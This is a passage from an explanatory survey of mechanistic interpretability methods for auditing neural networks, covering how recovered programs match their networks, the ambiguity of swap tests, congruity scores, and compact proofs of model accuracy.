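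A different simplification had the opposite effect. It put all the attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several, and it matched the original closely except on text nested more deeply than in training. On that text, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so an auditor relying on the simplified version would have overestimated the network.

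Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention head at a time. Simplifying a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the code, like the induction heads that Huang and colleagues recovered, had the largest effect. For repeated words that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified network agreed with it 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in programming languages that were not in the training data. Agreement did not drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

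These experiments used small networks and simplified one part of each. A complete recovered program simplifies many parts, so it might diverge further from its network. Later work with other methods has found similar failures. Three of the programs that Huang and colleagues recovered using short inputs stopped matching their networks on longer ones, and an alignment map that Sutter and colleagues trained failed on sentences with new names. Auditors should therefore test a program on inputs unlike those used to extract it.

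### Several programs for one network

Even a program that matches the network on every possible input may reach its answers in a different way. For example, there are at least two ways to calculate whether exactly one of two facts is true:

```
(a or b) and not (a and b)
(a and not b) or (b and not a)
```

The programs always give the same answers but compute different intermediate values, so swapping those values between runs might seem a good way to find out which program a network uses.

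Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that this test can fail to identify a single right program. They trained a network on this task with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough that they could try every group of units as the possible location of a variable. They tested two candidate programs, and both passed every swap, each at several locations. They also worked in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting them. Many parts did the task perfectly, and a single part could have several valid interpretations.

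Sutter and colleagues had found misleading matches using very complicated maps, but this ambiguity arose with ordinary groups of units. However, the task has only four possible inputs, so few swaps can distinguish one program from another. A larger task might rule out more candidates.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or change the network's behaviour. An auditor could predict outputs with either program. But to justify a decision, an investigator may have to say which intermediate conclusion led to it, and the swaps would support two different accounts.

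In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use ideas from the philosophy of science to choose between rival explanations. They give most weight to whether an explanation is simple, predicts new observations, and is hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change would worsen its fit to the data or complicate it without improving the fit enough. A program with a special exception for every known mismatch is easy to vary, because its author could have added different exceptions to fit different data. How rival explanations rank on simplicity can depend on whether one counts their parts or measures the length of their descriptions.

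### Comparing networks without writing out the program

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks work in the same way without first writing down how they work, so they don't have to choose one description. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their method makes variants of a network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then compares the internal values of the original network, a variant and a second network. If both networks work in the same way, the variant should be closer to the original about half the time, and the second network should be closer the other half. If *f* is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score, called congruity, is:

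```
congruity = 1 − |2f − 1|
```

When *f* is 0.5, the score is 1. When *f* is 0.95, the variant is nearly always closer and the score is only 0.1.

To test the method, the researchers designed six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two rely on counting. The researchers turned each procedure into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

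The researchers also compared how language models complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one mechanism for this task and Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. An auditor might therefore be able to study a small model and apply the findings to a larger one in the same family. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and the researchers could not explain why. They also relied on the earlier studies to identify which components they could safely alter.

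In principle, an auditor could compile a recovered program into a network and measure that network's congruity with the trained one. None of the paper's three applications tests this use, and the result would be hard to interpret if the compiled network had a very different layout from the trained one.

### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by what it helps them prove. Anyone can prove a network's exact accuracy on a finite task by running it on every input. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove a useful lower bound on that accuracy with much less computation. A good explanation therefore gives a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

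They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to check them all. Each transformer has a single attention head and no feed-forward layers. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the transformer usually outputs the largest number.

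| Method of proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Use the structure of attention | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the fuller explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second method works because attention averages the contributions of the numbers it receives, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot cause a larger error than the worst of them could by itself. For the input 5, 17, 40, 9, the proof uses simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 5, 5, 40, 9 and 17, 17, 40, 9. If the network is right on all the relevant simpler inputs, it must be right on the original. Checking these inputs and reusing intermediate results takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every input.

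The third method also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proof assumes that each does as much harm as the worst of them could, rather than checking them one by one. The guaranteed accuracy drops to 70.2%, although the networks are right 99.92% of the time.

Some of the other short proofs replace the exact attention scores with a simple approximation. One of these guarantees 67.5% on average. These proofs tended to give tighter guarantees for networks whose attention scores were closer to the approximation. This suggests that a better-fitting explanation gives a better guarantee, even without a longer proof.

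A wrong explanation of a network cannot produce a false guarantee of its accuracy if the program that calculates the guarantee is sound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires that this program never return a figure above the network's true accuracy, whatever explanation it is given. If the explanation is poor, the program may guarantee only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network and therefore useless. Match accuracy lacks this protection, because a wrong recovered program can still score well on an unrepresentative sample.

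Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare conflicting explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier studies had proposed different mechanisms for these networks, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, with a proof three times as fast as running every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence for the new explanation in those 45%, but it doesn't show how well the explanation describes the others.

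### Extending compact proofs to larger networks

The transformers in the first compact proofs had no position-by-position layers, whose ReLUs make them harder to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained one such layer in a network that adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, where 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had run the layer on every input to show what it computes, but had not shown how it does so.

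Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each unit in the layer. They could therefore use standard mathematics to bound the layer's error without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The time needed to compute the bound grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

Deeper networks pose a further problem because an explanation usually leaves a small unexplained remainder in each part of the network. These remainders may largely cancel out, but researchers who don't know why must assume in a proof that they add up. Even in a one-layer network, when Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small.

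Researchers also had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which describes the activity in many layers using one shared list of features. The general proof adds up the errors that arise as the features pass from layer to layer. One source of error is that several features can affect the same unit, so the researchers trained crosscoders to make one feature dominate each unit. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, this raised the dominant feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activity almost as well as before.

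Compact proofs give meaningful bounds for a single position-by-position layer, but not yet for the whole model, so an auditor cannot currently use them to confirm an explanation of an entire large language model.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

The evidence required for a recovered program depends on whether an auditor uses it to explain a network that stays in service or engineers run it in place of the network.

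A recovered program has to reproduce the network's mistakes to explain the network, but it is a better replacement if it avoids them. Suppose a network is right on 90% of inputs and a program recovered from it is always right. The program's match accuracy is only 90%, just enough to pass the threshold that Huang and colleagues use, and it explains none of the network's failures. It would still be an ideal replacement. The simplified attention in the bracket experiment is a milder example. It did slightly better than the original on deeply nested text, which made it a less accurate explanation but a more attractive replacement.

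A program that replaces the network has to perform well enough and pass its own verification, but it doesn't have to match what the network does. The three-line program for finding the most frequent letter is easy to verify because each letter's score is its share of the text multiplied by 10,000. In exact arithmetic, the most frequent letter therefore scores highest, however long the text. Huang and colleagues tested the network only on inputs of up to 150 tokens, but anyone who runs the program instead can rely on this proof for longer texts without knowing what the network would do with them.

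Replacing the network with the program also makes editing straightforward again, because changing a line of the program changes the system. If the program only explains the network, engineers who edit it still have to retrain the network or compile the edited program into a new one.

When the network stays in service, an auditor can still use an imperfect program if they limit what they claim for it. To justify a warning about an aircraft 1.4 km away, they can run the program and the network on that case, then again with only the distance changed, to 2.5 km. If the two agree both times, that gives some support to the program's account of how distance affected this warning, even if the program fails on other cases. Engineers could also run the program alongside the network and have people review every disagreement. At a match accuracy of 95%, people would have to review 50,000 of every million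 decisions, so this would require a much closer match or a system that makes few decisions.

Engineers can replace a network with the recovered program only if the program does the job well enough. They often choose networks for tasks with messy inputs that nobody knows how to write a short program to handle, and Huang and colleagues doubt that any short program describes a whole language model. In such cases, the auditor has to rely on explanations of parts of the network and check each one on the inputs where a mistake would do the most harm.
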